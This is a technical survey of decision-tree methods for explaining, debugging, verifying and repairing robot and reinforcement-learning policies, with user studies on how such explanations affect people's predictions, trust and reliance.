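An abstract policy graph shows how a policy moves between groups of similar situations. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build one from recorded steps. Their program first groups the states by the action that the policy takes. It then splits each group by whichever yes-or-no feature makes the largest difference to expected future reward, and stops when no feature matters much. Finally, it counts how often the robot moves from each group to every other. The importance of a feature $f$ within a group is

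$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states in which the feature is "no" and "yes", and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected rewards in those states.

Suppose the household robot lowers its arm in a group of states, and the cup is over the table in 80% of them. The expected reward is 90 if the cup is over the table and 40 if it isn't. The importance is $(40 - 90)\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = -20$. The program ignores the sign, so with a threshold of 5 it separates the two kinds of state. But if the cup is not over the table in only 1% of the states, the absolute value of the importance drops to 4.97, and the program leaves the dangerous states in the same group as the safe ones. An engineer who wants the graph to show rare accidents has to lower the threshold or separate those states herself.

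Topin and Veloso tested their method on a simulated production task, in which an agent makes items from other items. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Using data from only 10% of them, the program still correctly identified whether a feature mattered over 93% of the time. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the number of groups grew less than proportionally to the number of items. This is encouraging for larger problems, but the task's features were all yes-or-no. A robot's continuous readings would first have to be converted into features of that kind, such as whether the cup is over the table.

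The graph also leaves out how the robot got into a group. Suppose the robot takes clean cups to the table and dirty ones to the dishwasher, and earns the same reward for both. The program then doesn't split the group "carrying a cup". If half the cups are clean, the graph gives each destination a probability of 50%, even though where a cup goes depends entirely on whether it is clean. In Topin and Veloso's tests with random outcomes, predictions became steadily less accurate as they extended further ahead.

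Bewley and Lawry take the robot's movement into account when they choose the splits. Their tree, TripleTree, scores each possible test by

$$Q^* = \theta_A\frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V\frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D\frac{Q_D}{I_D}.$$

The three terms concern the action, the expected future reward and the change in state from one step to the next. In each term, $Q$ is how much the test reduces the variation within the groups. $I$ is the variation in the data before any splits, and it puts the terms on a common scale. The engineer chooses the weights $\theta$. If only $\theta_A$ is above zero, the result is an ordinary tree of actions. Separating the states in which the gripper opens over the table from those in which it opens over the floor would not improve that tree's fit, because the action is the same. TripleTree can separate them because the reward and the cup's next movement differ, as long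 as the recorded data contain the cup's true position.

Bewley and Lawry applied TripleTree to a network that lands a simulated spacecraft, and selected a tree with 450 leaves. The task is the same from the left as from the right, but the tree showed that the network flies a wider curve when it approaches from the right. It sometimes misses the landing zone and has to shuffle along the ground to reach it. This network had the highest score in a public collection, so its score did not reveal the problem. However, TripleTree predicted movement less well in this task than in a simpler driving task, and 450 leaves are too many to read at once. Bewley and Lawry found the asymmetry by plotting two inputs at a time.

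An engineer who needs to predict only the next few moves can use a much smaller model. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) start many simulated runs from the robot's present state and let the original policy control them. They group the runs by the next action, then divide each group by the action after that, and so on. The nodes of the resulting tree are actions instead of tests, and each has a probability, an expected reward and examples of states that lead to it.

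One study used decision trees to explain a policy that decides the order in which cities should start vaccination during an epidemic. One tree showed that the policy chose cities with many people still at risk before those with the most infections, presumably because vaccination takes time to have an effect. When the trees restricted the policy's choices, its average score fell by 1.6%, compared with 23.0% for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model near one input. But the original network still chose among the actions that each tree allowed, so the small loss shows that the trees contained good actions, not that a reader could predict which branch the policy would follow.

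Their trees also leave out what follows unlikely actions. They used 2,000 simulated runs and didn't extend any branch with fewer than 250 of them, so the tree stops wherever a sequence of actions has a probability below 12.5%. If the household robot drops 2% of its cups, its tree would not show what it does after a drop. If nobody has put a cloth over a chair in the simulator, the tree can't include the accident.

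The level of abstraction determines how far ahead a tree of the robot's upcoming actions extends. If each node is a motor command and the robot sends fifty a second, ten levels cover a fifth of a second. If each node is a skill that lasts two seconds, ten levels cover twenty seconds, which gives a person time to react.

### Trees for single neurons

The trees described so far copy a policy's choices, but an engineer can also fit a tree to one part of a network. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, Wang and colleagues fit a separate tree to each neuron of a small control network. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from the robot's state, so its paths describe the situations in which the neuron responds.

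In the household robot, such a tree might show that a certain neuron becomes active when the cup is close to the tabletop and moving down. The engineer then knows where in the network to look, but not yet whether the gripper depends on this neuron. She can test that by holding the neuron's activity constant and checking whether the gripper still opens.

Explaining each neuron with its own decision tree works best for small networks. Thirty trees with eight leaves each give a person 240 leaves to read, and a model with billions of parameters has far too many neurons to explain this way. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated situations, in which case no short name describes it correctly.

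### Behaviour trees as a source of explanations

Many robots already have a readable structure above their motor commands, such as a behaviour tree, which is a program that sequences skills and decides what to do when one fails. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how it works. The program regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the top of the tree to its branches. Each branch ends in either a condition, which checks whether something is true, or an action, which runs a skill. Both report success or failure, and an action can also report that it is still running. A *sequence* runs its branches in order until one doesn't succeed, and a *fallback* runs them in order until one doesn't fail.

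Here is a small behaviour tree for the cups:

```
Fallback
  Sequence
    Is there free space on the table?
    Put the cup on the table
  Put the cup on the worktop
```

If the table has free space, the robot puts the cup there. If it doesn't, the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to the worktop.

Earlier methods answer "why are you doing this?" by naming a node higher up in the tree, such as the task to which the current action belongs. Love and colleagues wanted to answer questions of the form "why A and not B?" Their method has four steps:

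1. Record the result of every node and every change in the state while the robot works.
2. Build a graph of causes and effects. Some links follow from the tree itself, since a sequence runs its second branch only if the first succeeds. An engineer has to supply others, such as which readings a condition uses.
3. Change one earlier value in the graph, recalculate everything that depends on it, and check whether the robot would have done B. Repeat this for all possible values.
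4. If no single change leads to B, try two changes at once, then three, up to a limit.

Suppose someone asks why the robot chose the table and not the worktop. The method changes "free space" from yes to no, finds that the robot would then have used the worktop, and gives the free space as the reason. The person can then ask why there was free space. If the robot had moved a plate a minute earlier, the method can use the recorded history to trace the free space back to that action. This is why Love and colleagues call the explanations temporal.

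The search can become large. Forty values with three alternatives each allow 120 single changes, 7,020 pairs of changes and 266,760 triples. Love and colleagues report that their method still gives correct answers in real time for a range of simulated behaviour trees. The method assumes that every node always gives the same result for the same inputs, which may not be true of a physical gripper.

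If the behaviour tree controls the robot, the explanation describes the rule that actually chose the skill, but not what happens inside the skill. The skill "Put the cup on the table" may itself be a neural network. Its definition of success can also be wrong. If the skill reports success whenever the gripper is empty, it will do so even when the cup is on the floor. And if the engineer has left out the link between the camera image and "free space", the search can't identify the cloth as the problem.

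### Turning a path into prose

Most people who own a household robot won't want to read a list of thresholds. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn such a list into prose. They copy a policy into a decision tree with DAgger and extract the tree's path for the current state. They then give the language model this path, the action, a description of the surroundings and a few worked examples.

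Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simple simulated worlds, not on robots. In their main test, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of whom lie under rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for each action. Under the "search" policy, the agents explore every room before they clear any rubble or help anyone, while under the "rescue" policy they clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them.

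In some situations, both policies lead to the same action now but different actions at the next step. An expert checked 20 explanations of such situations for agents that followed the search policy. The language model identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases when it received the tree path, but never when it received examples of the agent's past behaviour instead, or no information about its behaviour. Without the path, it assumed that the agent would rescue people first.

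But in the same situations, the explanations named the agent's destination correctly in only 35% of cases, and in 25% when it was heading to a more distant room. An explanation could therefore correctly state that the agent was exploring but name the wrong room. The path also contains only the tests that led to the current action. When a "rescue" agent was about to reach its goal, the language model correctly predicted its next action in 40% of cases from the path-based explanation, compared with 65% from an explanation written without any information about the agent's behaviour.

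Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were at least about four times as high with the path-based prose as with each of three alternatives: the path as plain text, prose based on examples of past behaviour, and no explanation. (Their main text and appendix disagree on which odds ratio belongs to which comparison.) The comparison with plain text is the most useful for judging narration, because both versions contain the same path. But the benefit may not carry over to other systems. Love and colleagues cite a user study on behaviour trees in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from a fixed template.

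A language model can also add false statements to an explanation. Zhang and colleagues found fewer of these when the model received the tree path, but some remained. They found no significant relation between the statements participants marked as false and those that were false, and concluded that people can't reliably spot such errors. Their data are too weak to show this. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from its standard error, of about 0.3 to 10, which includes both poor and very good detection. It would still be unwise to rely on readers to find the errors. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much as the better one, or more.

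For the cup, the path might contain two tests: the cup is at least 5 cm inside the edge, and it is less than 2 cm above the tabletop. A language model could turn this into "The robot gently placed the cup near the edge so that you could reach it." Neither "gently" nor "so that you could reach it" comes from the path. A listener might conclude that the robot takes account of where people are, and so stand too close to it.

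The engineer can reduce this risk by using a template for the facts and letting the language model change only the wording. She should also check a sample of explanations and mark whether each claim comes from the path, the description of the surroundings or neither.

### Testing the names

Every level above motor commands depends on a translation. Software turns a camera image into "10 cm inside the edge", and someone decides that a stretch of movement is "put down" or that its goal is to set the table. Engineers often can't avoid this step, because tests on raw pixels are meaningless. Names also give people something they can correct. But abstraction moves part of the error from the tree into the translation.

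The effect of a wrong name depends on whether the robot uses it. If the robot's policy receives "10 cm inside the edge" as an input, the explanation gives the robot's actual reason for letting go, even though it is wrong about the table. The engineer can find the fault by checking the name against the actual scene. But if the policy works directly from the camera image and separate software produces the names for a surrogate tree, a wrong name can also make the explanation wrong about the robot. The network may have recognised the cloth and let go for a different reason.

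The tree's agreement with the network doesn't measure these errors, so the names need their own fidelity test. The engineer can compare the software's value for each named feature with an independent measurement. Suppose the software finds the table edge to within 2 cm in 485 of 500 placements, or 97%, but is right in only five of the 20 placements where a cloth hung over a chair. Despite its high overall accuracy, it fails in most of the cases that matter. She should therefore report the accuracy separately for different conditions, and for values close to the tree's thresholds, where a small error changes the path through the tree.

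The more named features a path tests, the more accurate each one needs to be. If a path tests five features, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all five are correct in only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of decisions. Some of the errors won't change the action, but the reader will still get a false account of the scene.

The engineer can test a skill's name by running the skill alone from many starting positions, as Wen and colleagues did, and counting how often it does what the name describes. A goal is harder to test because different goals can lead to the same behaviour, so she has to create a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. If the robot seems to be setting the table but might only be emptying the sink, she can leave a clean cup on the worktop. The robot should fetch the cup only if it is setting the table.

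### Matching the level to the question

The engineer should choose the level by asking who wants to know what. These are some of the questions that people might ask about the household robot:

| Question | Reader | Level | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the gripper open on command, or did the cup slip? | Technician | Motor commands | Log of commands and sensor readings |
| Why did the robot let go at this spot? | Engineer | Named features | Path through a decision tree, with measurements to check the names |
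| Which part of the network responds as the cup nears the table? | Researcher | Named features, for one neuron at a time | Tree fitted to each neuron |
| Does the robot handle cups differently on its left and right? | Safety inspector | Named features, over many episodes | TripleTree |
| Why did it choose the table and not the worktop? | Owner | Skills | Counterfactual from a behaviour tree |
| What might it do in the next twenty seconds? | Operator with a stop button | Skills | Local tree of possible actions |
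| What was it trying to do? | Family member or visitor | Goals | One or two sentences, checked against the robot's actual task |

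## Using a tree to find and correct faults

If a delivery robot stops in front of a parked trolley and never moves again, an engineer has to find the part of the policy that causes this and change it without spoiling the rest. A decision tree is well suited to this because each leaf covers a definite set of situations, and she can change its action by hand. But if the tree is only a copy of the network that drives the robot, she may find a fault that the network doesn't have, or repair the tree without changing the robot's behaviour.

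### Explanations that a person can correct

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out how a learning system should explain itself to a user who wants to correct it. The explanation should be:

- **sound**: everything in it is true of the model;
- **complete**: it omits nothing important that the model uses;
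- **not overwhelming**: the user can take it in and has a reason to read it.

The system should also let users make corrections in the explanation itself, act on every correction, show the effect of even small ones, and let users undo any correction.

They tested these principles on a program that sorts messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with ten labelled examples. In one version, the program listed the words it relied on, and users could add words, remove them or change their weights. In the other, users could only label more messages. After half an hour, the 40 people who used the first version scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked than the 37 who used the second. Their programs also sorted messages better, with an average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.85 against 0.77.

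The advantage disappeared when Kulesza and colleagues let the programs use every word in the labelled messages. The people without explanations then did better, 0.94 to 0.87, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting explanations therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce, as they usually are for stumbles and near-collisions. However, sorting messages is much simpler than controlling a robot.

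The message sorter's explanations could be sound, complete and brief because its designers chose a simple model and limited it to ten words at the start. Explanations of a robot's policy can rarely be all three. Explaining a network as a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, as Kulesza and colleagues point out, because it describes a different model. Cutting the tree to three levels to fit on a page makes the explanation less complete as well. If the tree drives the robot, the full tree is a sound and complete explanation, but it may have over a thousand nodes.

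The engineer can get a shorter answer by asking a narrower question. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues fit a tree to a policy and use it to answer three kinds of question: why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action. The last kind is especially useful for finding faults. To answer "When does the robot stop?", the engineer needs only the leaves whose action is "stop", so the answer can be complete even though it leaves out most of the tree.

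Correcting a surrogate tree doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the surrogate only approximates the controller that runs the robot. When the tree itself controls the robot, an engineer can quickly restore the old version after a bad edit. But she can't undo a collision the edit has caused, so she should test every edit in a simulator first.

### Repairing a navigation policy leaf by leaf

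In *XAI-N*, Roth and colleagues repaired a tree copied from a network that steers a wheeled robot among obstacles and pedestrians. Of the tree's 213 inputs, 210 show which parts of a grid around the robot contain obstacles, now and at the two previous steps. The other three give the position of the goal and the robot's last action.

One common fault in such robots is freezing, where the robot stands still in front of an obstacle. Waiting may be sensible if the obstacle is a person walking past. If it is a trolley, the inputs stay the same, the tree keeps choosing "stop", and the robot waits forever. The repair has four steps:

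1. Find every leaf whose action is "stop".
2. Check whether the tests on the path to that leaf allow the obstacles to be stationary.
3. If so, replace "stop" with a turn on the spot, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right and to the right otherwise.
4. Run the edited tree and count the freezes again.

This procedure changed 30 of a tree's 311 leaves, and the share of runs with freezing fell from 28% to zero. The program found the leaves without running the robot, which would be very hard to do with a network. But the program selects any leaf where the obstacles could be stationary. If that leaf also covers a pedestrian walking across the robot's path, the robot now turns there too. Roth and colleagues report only the freezing rate for this repair, so their figures don't show whether it caused more collisions.

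Another fault is oscillation, where the robot keeps turning left and right as it goes around an obstacle. No single leaf shows this, because each turn may look reasonable by itself. The program runs the tree in a simulator for 20 episodes, looks for oscillation in the last five steps, and marks the leaves used in those steps. It then assigns slower movements to the marked leaves. It can also split a leaf and slow the robot only in the part where oscillation occurred, but in the reported test it changed whole leaves.

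The program changed 11 nodes. These are the results for a simulated arrangement of obstacles that none of the policies had met in training:

| | Network | Tree before repair | Tree after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with oscillation | 100% | 95% | 6% |
| Average length of oscillation | 8.07 m | 1.73 m | 1.33 m |
| Runs with a crash | 0% | 67% | 4% |
| Average reward per step | 0.226 | −0.276 | 0.241 |

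The repair was meant to stop oscillation, but it also prevented most of the crashes, probably because the robot moved more slowly near obstacles. The repaired tree still crashes in one run out of 25 and the network never did, so Roth and colleagues are too generous in considering the crashing resolved. They also picked a tree that oscillated a lot to demonstrate the repair, so the improvement may be smaller for a typical tree.

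An edit to one leaf can affect the whole episode. It changes the action only in the situations that the leaf covers, but the new action then leads the robot into situations it used to avoid. In a simulated warehouse where an agent follows a person, Roth and colleagues changed 381 of a tree's 1,559 nodes to stop the agent getting in the person's way. This worked, but the agent's average path length grew from 9.45 to 17.3. The engineer therefore has to repeat all her tests after each edit, including those for faults she wasn't trying to fix.

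### Smaller trees and tests on physical robots

Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *MSVIPER*, developed the method further by recording the teacher in several surroundings of increasing difficulty. For obstacle avoidance, this gave a tree with 411 nodes, against 2,651 when they used VIPER in a single setting. They then made four repairs to trees of various sizes:

| Fault | Nodes changed | Before | After |
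|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing indoors | 12 of 319 | 100% | 5% |
| Oscillation indoors | 11 of 1,429 | 96% | 6% |
| Vibration on rough ground | 1 of 17 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Oscillation on rough ground | 2 of 17 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

The vibration score adds up how fast the robot's body has been rolling and pitching over the last few steps. The outdoor repairs were far less effective than the indoor ones, reducing vibration by about 9% and oscillation by 17%. A tree with 17 nodes has at most nine leaves, and each leaf probably covers too many situations for one change to suit them all.

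To compare repairs, Roth and colleagues divide the relative improvement by the number of nodes changed:

$$e = \frac{|M_2 - M_1|}{M_1 N_+},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the values of the fault measure before and after, and $N_+$ is the number of nodes changed or added. For indoor freezing, $e = 95/(100 \times 12) \approx 0.079$. They also multiply $e$ by the size of the tree, which gives about 25 for the freezing repair and 122 for the indoor oscillation repair. Most of that difference comes from the second tree having over four times as many nodes. An engineer who wants a readable tree shouldn't count its size in its favour.

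They tested their trees on physical robots, using a Jackal and a TurtleBot indoors among moving people and a Husky on uneven ground. In *XAI-N*, they had also driven a Jackal among pedestrians. These trials show that edited trees can control real robots, but how much the repairs help there is less certain. The figures for the *XAI-N* oscillation repair come from a simulator, and it is unclear from the main text of *MSVIPER* whether the indoor percentages do too.

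### Proving that a tree doesn't have a fault

A test run covers one starting state, whereas formal verification covers every state in a stated range. A program called a solver searches that range for a state in which the policy does something forbidden. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, the solver looks for any state below a certain height in which the policy pushes a spacecraft down towards the ground. If it finds one, the craft may crash. If it proves that none exists, the policy never makes that mistake below that height.

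A tree's behaviour is relatively easy to verify because each leaf corresponds to a short list of inequalities. For Atari *Pong*, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

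They proved different things about different systems:

| Tree | What they proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 nodes plus a repair, simplified *Pong* | The paddle never misses the ball | No friction; the ball starts in the upper half with a minimum vertical speed |
| 3 nodes, cart moving right with a pole | The pole stays above a set height | The first 10 steps of an episode, with linear approximations of the physics |
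| 3 nodes with linear leaves, cart and pole | The pole settles upright | A start within 0.03 of rest in every input, with approximated physics |
| 769 nodes, Atari *Pong* | Small changes to the inputs don't change the action | Five states, with no guarantee that the action is a good one |

In the simplified game, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. It is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there, because the same argument then applies to every later descent. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so the solver has to consider at most $2 \times 20 / 1 = 40$ steps.

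The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced this to a region where the tree's action was clearly poor. After they added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

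The network that the tree had copied didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. The proof about the tree would apply to the network only if both chose the same action in every state the proof covers, and the engineer would have to verify the network as well to establish that. A counterexample is more useful for checking the network because it is a specific starting state, and the engineer can run the network from there to see whether it fails too.

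Even when the tree controls the robot, a proof covers only the fault that someone has described. Kohler and colleagues say that choosing questions to cover all risks is an open problem, and they used 500 random questions per task in their own experiments. The physics can also be a weak point, because a balancing cart modelled for ten steps with linear equations is much simpler than a walking robot on wet grass.

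### Changing what the policy pays attention to

Changing a leaf's action can't correct a fault when the policy bases its choice on the wrong input. The *Pong* agent, for example, followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues could see this in the tree because its inputs had names. They corrected it by removing the opponent from the concepts the agent could use and retraining the agent.

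A programmer can sometimes make such a correction without retraining. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces INTERPRETER, which copies a network into a tree written as a short program. For Atari games, separate software supplies the objects' positions, so the tests refer to objects instead of pixels. The paper reports that such programs can be edited to correct misdirected behaviour in these games. An edit for *Pong* might look like this invented example:

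```
before:  if opponent_y - paddle_y > 3: move up
after:   if ball_y - paddle_y > 3: move up
```

The corrected line follows the ball, but the number 3 comes from training on the opponent's position and may not suit the ball. Other lines may still depend on the opponent, for example through its speed. Removing the input and retraining is slower but more thorough. With either method, the engineer should test the result with the opponent hidden, because the original agent also scored well in ordinary games.

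*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later used the same framework as Delfosse and colleagues, applying ECLAIRE, a method that turns a trained network into explicit if-then rules. An engineer could search these rules for an object that should not affect the decision. This is easy in a game with three moving objects, but a household robot's camera may show hundreds, and the engineer would first have to decide which of them the robot should ignore.

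### Four cases of fault

When the network drives the robot and the engineer reads a surrogate, a fault can be in both, in neither, or in only one of them:

| Network | Tree | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Fault | Real fault found | Start the network in states that reach the faulty leaf, and see whether it fails too |
| No fault | Fault | False alarm | Do the same, and see whether the network behaves correctly |
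| Fault | No fault | Missed fault | Collect the network's own failures, and compare the tree's actions in the moments before them |
| No fault | No fault | Correctly cleared | Test both on many independent and disturbed runs |

In the *XAI-N* experiment, both the network and the unrepaired tree oscillated in nearly every run, so the tree revealed a real fault. Only the tree crashed, however, so an engineer who judged the network by its tree would have raised a false alarm. The tree also greatly understated the oscillation, which had an average length of 1.73 m in the tree and 8.07 m in the network. A tree that oscillated slightly less could have hidden the fault completely.

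The engineer should check a suspicious leaf using states that the network itself visits. If the network never reaches that leaf's situations in ordinary driving, a bad action there may be harmless until someone pushes the robot. For a fault like the one in *Pong*, she also has to change the surroundings to break the usual correlation.

To find faults that are missing from the tree, she has to start with the network and examine its falls and near-collisions in the logs, simulated runs with added disturbances, and states in which the two models disagree. This is necessary even when the tree has a high fidelity score, because the few steps on which it disagrees with the network may be the dangerous ones, as in the earlier stair example.

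Suppose a network has ten faults, and its tree reproduces seven of them and adds five of its own. An engineer who finds every fault in the tree will list twelve, of which five are false alarms, and will miss three of the network's faults. The checks in the table would remove the false alarms but take some simulator time. Finding the three missing faults would require a separate search of the network's behaviour.

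No number of successful runs can prove that the network has no fault. The engineer may be able to prove that the tree has none, but this matters to bystanders only if the tree controls the robot in place of the network.

### Deploying the repaired tree or retraining the network

If the tree shows a fault that the network does not have, the robot needs no change. The engineer should correct the tree by adding to its training data the network's actions in the situations where the two differ, because editing the tree by hand would only make it look right in the situations she checked. If the network does have the fault, she can replace the network with the repaired tree or retrain the network.

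A repaired tree is a reasonable replacement for the network if it does at least as well on every safety measure, including those unrelated to the repair. In *MSVIPER*, the 411-node tree for obstacle avoidance received a reward of 0.30 per step in simulation and the network 0.29, so such a tree could be a candidate. When the task was to find and follow a person, the tree received only 0.19 and the network 0.464, a gap that a few edits are unlikely to close. The *XAI-N* tree that crashed in 4% of runs shouldn't replace a network that never crashed, even if the tree moves smoothly.

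Roth and colleagues designed their method for engineers who can't retrain, perhaps because the training would cost too much or the original data are gone. The robot must choose from a fixed list of actions, and its inputs must be numerical. A robot that sends continuous commands to twelve joints has no such list, and a tree for a robot that works from camera images would have no meaningful tests to edit. In these cases, retraining is usually the better choice.

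Retraining may not remove the fault either. The network in *XAI-N* was penalised for oscillating during training, but it still oscillated in every test run. The tree can show where the problem occurs, so that the engineer can train on more of those situations, increase the penalty or remove a misleading input. The old tree describes the network before retraining, so she then has to extract a new tree. She should also run the retrained network on every failure recorded so far.

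She can also keep the network and put one corrected rule in front of it, like the test Bastani and colleagues added to the top of their tree. If the inputs match the faulty situation, the rule chooses the action; otherwise the network does. This leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere unchanged and is easy to undo. But she can guarantee only what the rule does in that situation. Once the robot leaves it, the network resumes control, possibly from a position the robot has never been in.

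## Testing whether people trust the robot appropriately

An engineer may give a decision tree to people who can't change the robot but have to decide when to rely on it, such as the operators of a delivery robot. The tree helps them if, after reading it, they let the robot work where it is competent and step in where it isn't. Liking the tree or trusting the robot more doesn't show that their trust is appropriate.

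### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a robot but steer it herself because she has no time to switch it to automatic, or distrust it but let it drive because she is busy.

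Trust is appropriate if it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine that can't do the job. In one of Lee and See's examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads people to reject a machine that could help them, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. (Mehrotra et al. (2024), in a systematic review, cover several neighbouring terms, including warranted and justified trust.)

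An operator's trust can match a robot's average competence and still leave her unable to catch most of its mistakes. Suppose a robot acts correctly in 90% of situations and its operator relies on it 90% of the time. If she chooses at random when to step in, she prevents only a tenth of its mistakes. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution, which is how strongly trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust differs between functions and moments. An operator with specific trust might rely on the robot in corridors but watch it closely at doors. A decision tree could help her do this because each leaf describes a particular kind of situation.

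### Counting when people rely on the robot

Two rates show whether people rely on a robot appropriately:

$$r = \frac{\text{times people rely on the robot when it is right}}{\text{times the robot is right}}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{times people step in when it is wrong}}{\text{times the robot is wrong}}.$$

In this invented example, two groups of operators each make 200 decisions about the same robot, which is right 180 times and wrong 20 times:

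| | Without a tree | With a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the robot when it was right | 144 of 180 ($r$ = 80%) | 176 of 180 ($r$ = 98%) |
| Stepped in when it was wrong | 12 of 20 ($s$ = 60%) | 3 of 20 ($s$ = 15%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 78% | 89.5% |

The operators with a tree make more correct decisions overall, but they miss 17 of the 20 mistakes. Someone who always relied on the robot would score 90% without looking at it. If an unnecessary intervention takes one minute and a missed mistake takes 100 minutes to repair, the operators without a tree lose 836 minutes and those with a tree lose 1,704.

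The sum $r + s - 1$ measures how well people distinguish the robot's good decisions from its bad ones. It is 1 if they always succeed, and 0 if they always rely on the robot, never rely on it or decide at random. Here it falls from 0.40 without the tree to 0.13 with it. The engineer should still report both rates, because the sum treats the two kinds of error as equally serious.

To calculate the rates, she has to know what the robot would have done if nobody had stepped in. In a simulator, she can rerun the episode without the intervention. She also has to define reliance for each group. A manager may rely on the robot by approving it for use, and a passer-by may rely on it by walking in front of it.

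### Predicting a car from a very small tree

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested how well people could predict what a simulated self-driving car would do on a three-lane motorway. The car's policy was a decision tree of depth three, chosen from 200 policies that people had specified in earlier research. Each of the 231 participants received the policy in one of four formats: the tree, a text generated from the tree with a template, a simplified version of that text, or a program of if-else statements.

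The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. They then watched four eight-second clips, predicted what the car would do next in each, and rated their confidence.
2. They did the same prediction tasks again with the explanation in front of them.
3. They rated the explained car for usefulness, ease of use and trust, among other things.

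Tambwekar and Gombolay scored each person's improvement by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\delta_i^{\text{before}},$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the confidence rating, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who got all four wrong with a confidence of 0.4, and then all four right with a confidence of 0.8, would score $3.2 - (-1.6) = 4.8$. After the explanation, confidence raises the score if the prediction is right and lowers it if the prediction is wrong. People can therefore also improve their scores by becoming more confident in predictions that they had already got right.

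While they could see the explanation, people with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the template text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Improvement scores were 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program. But participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. An engineer who chose the format by asking users would therefore have picked one that helped them predict the car less well. The text formats compared less favourably with the tree and the program among people with more computer science experience, so the best format may depend on the reader.

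The format had no significant effect on trust ratings. People who saw the video in which the car crashed had a less favourable attitude towards the car than people who saw the other video, although the same policy had produced both. Seeing the crash may also have lowered their trust, but the data didn't meet the assumptions of the test that suggested this.

All four formats described the car's policy perfectly, and the tree had at most eight leaves. The experiment compared ways of presenting a short, faithful explanation, so its results may not apply to a tree with 1,024 leaves or one that differs from the network it copies. Someone who reads an unfaithful tree correctly will predict the tree's action and be wrong about the robot wherever the two disagree. (In Qian and colleagues' *Ms. Pac-Man* study, that prediction would have counted as correct.) Participants also never had to decide whether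 to let the car drive, so the experiment measured simulatability and opinions but not reliance.

### When a tree slows the team down

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied people who worked with a simulated robot in the video game *Minecraft*. Both the person and the robot collected materials for a house. The robot also made some of the parts, and the person did the building. Two hand-written trees, each with four leaves, controlled the robot. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other chose the robot's action.

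First, 48 participants watched recorded games with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or with the decision trees shown and their active branches highlighted. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the robot made its decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their answers about what it would do next, compared with no explanation.

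A second experiment tested whether this understanding made a team faster. Each of 30 participants built the house three times with robots that had identical programs but different explanations. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone. Even the novices had played *Minecraft* for at least 20 hours.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with no explanation. The trees gave them no such advantage, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the phrases. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still if they saw the robot's inference about their own behaviour as well as its choice of action. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so paying attention to the explanation hindered them more than it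 helped. The groups were small, and the researchers chose the cutoff between novices and experts only after looking at the building times.

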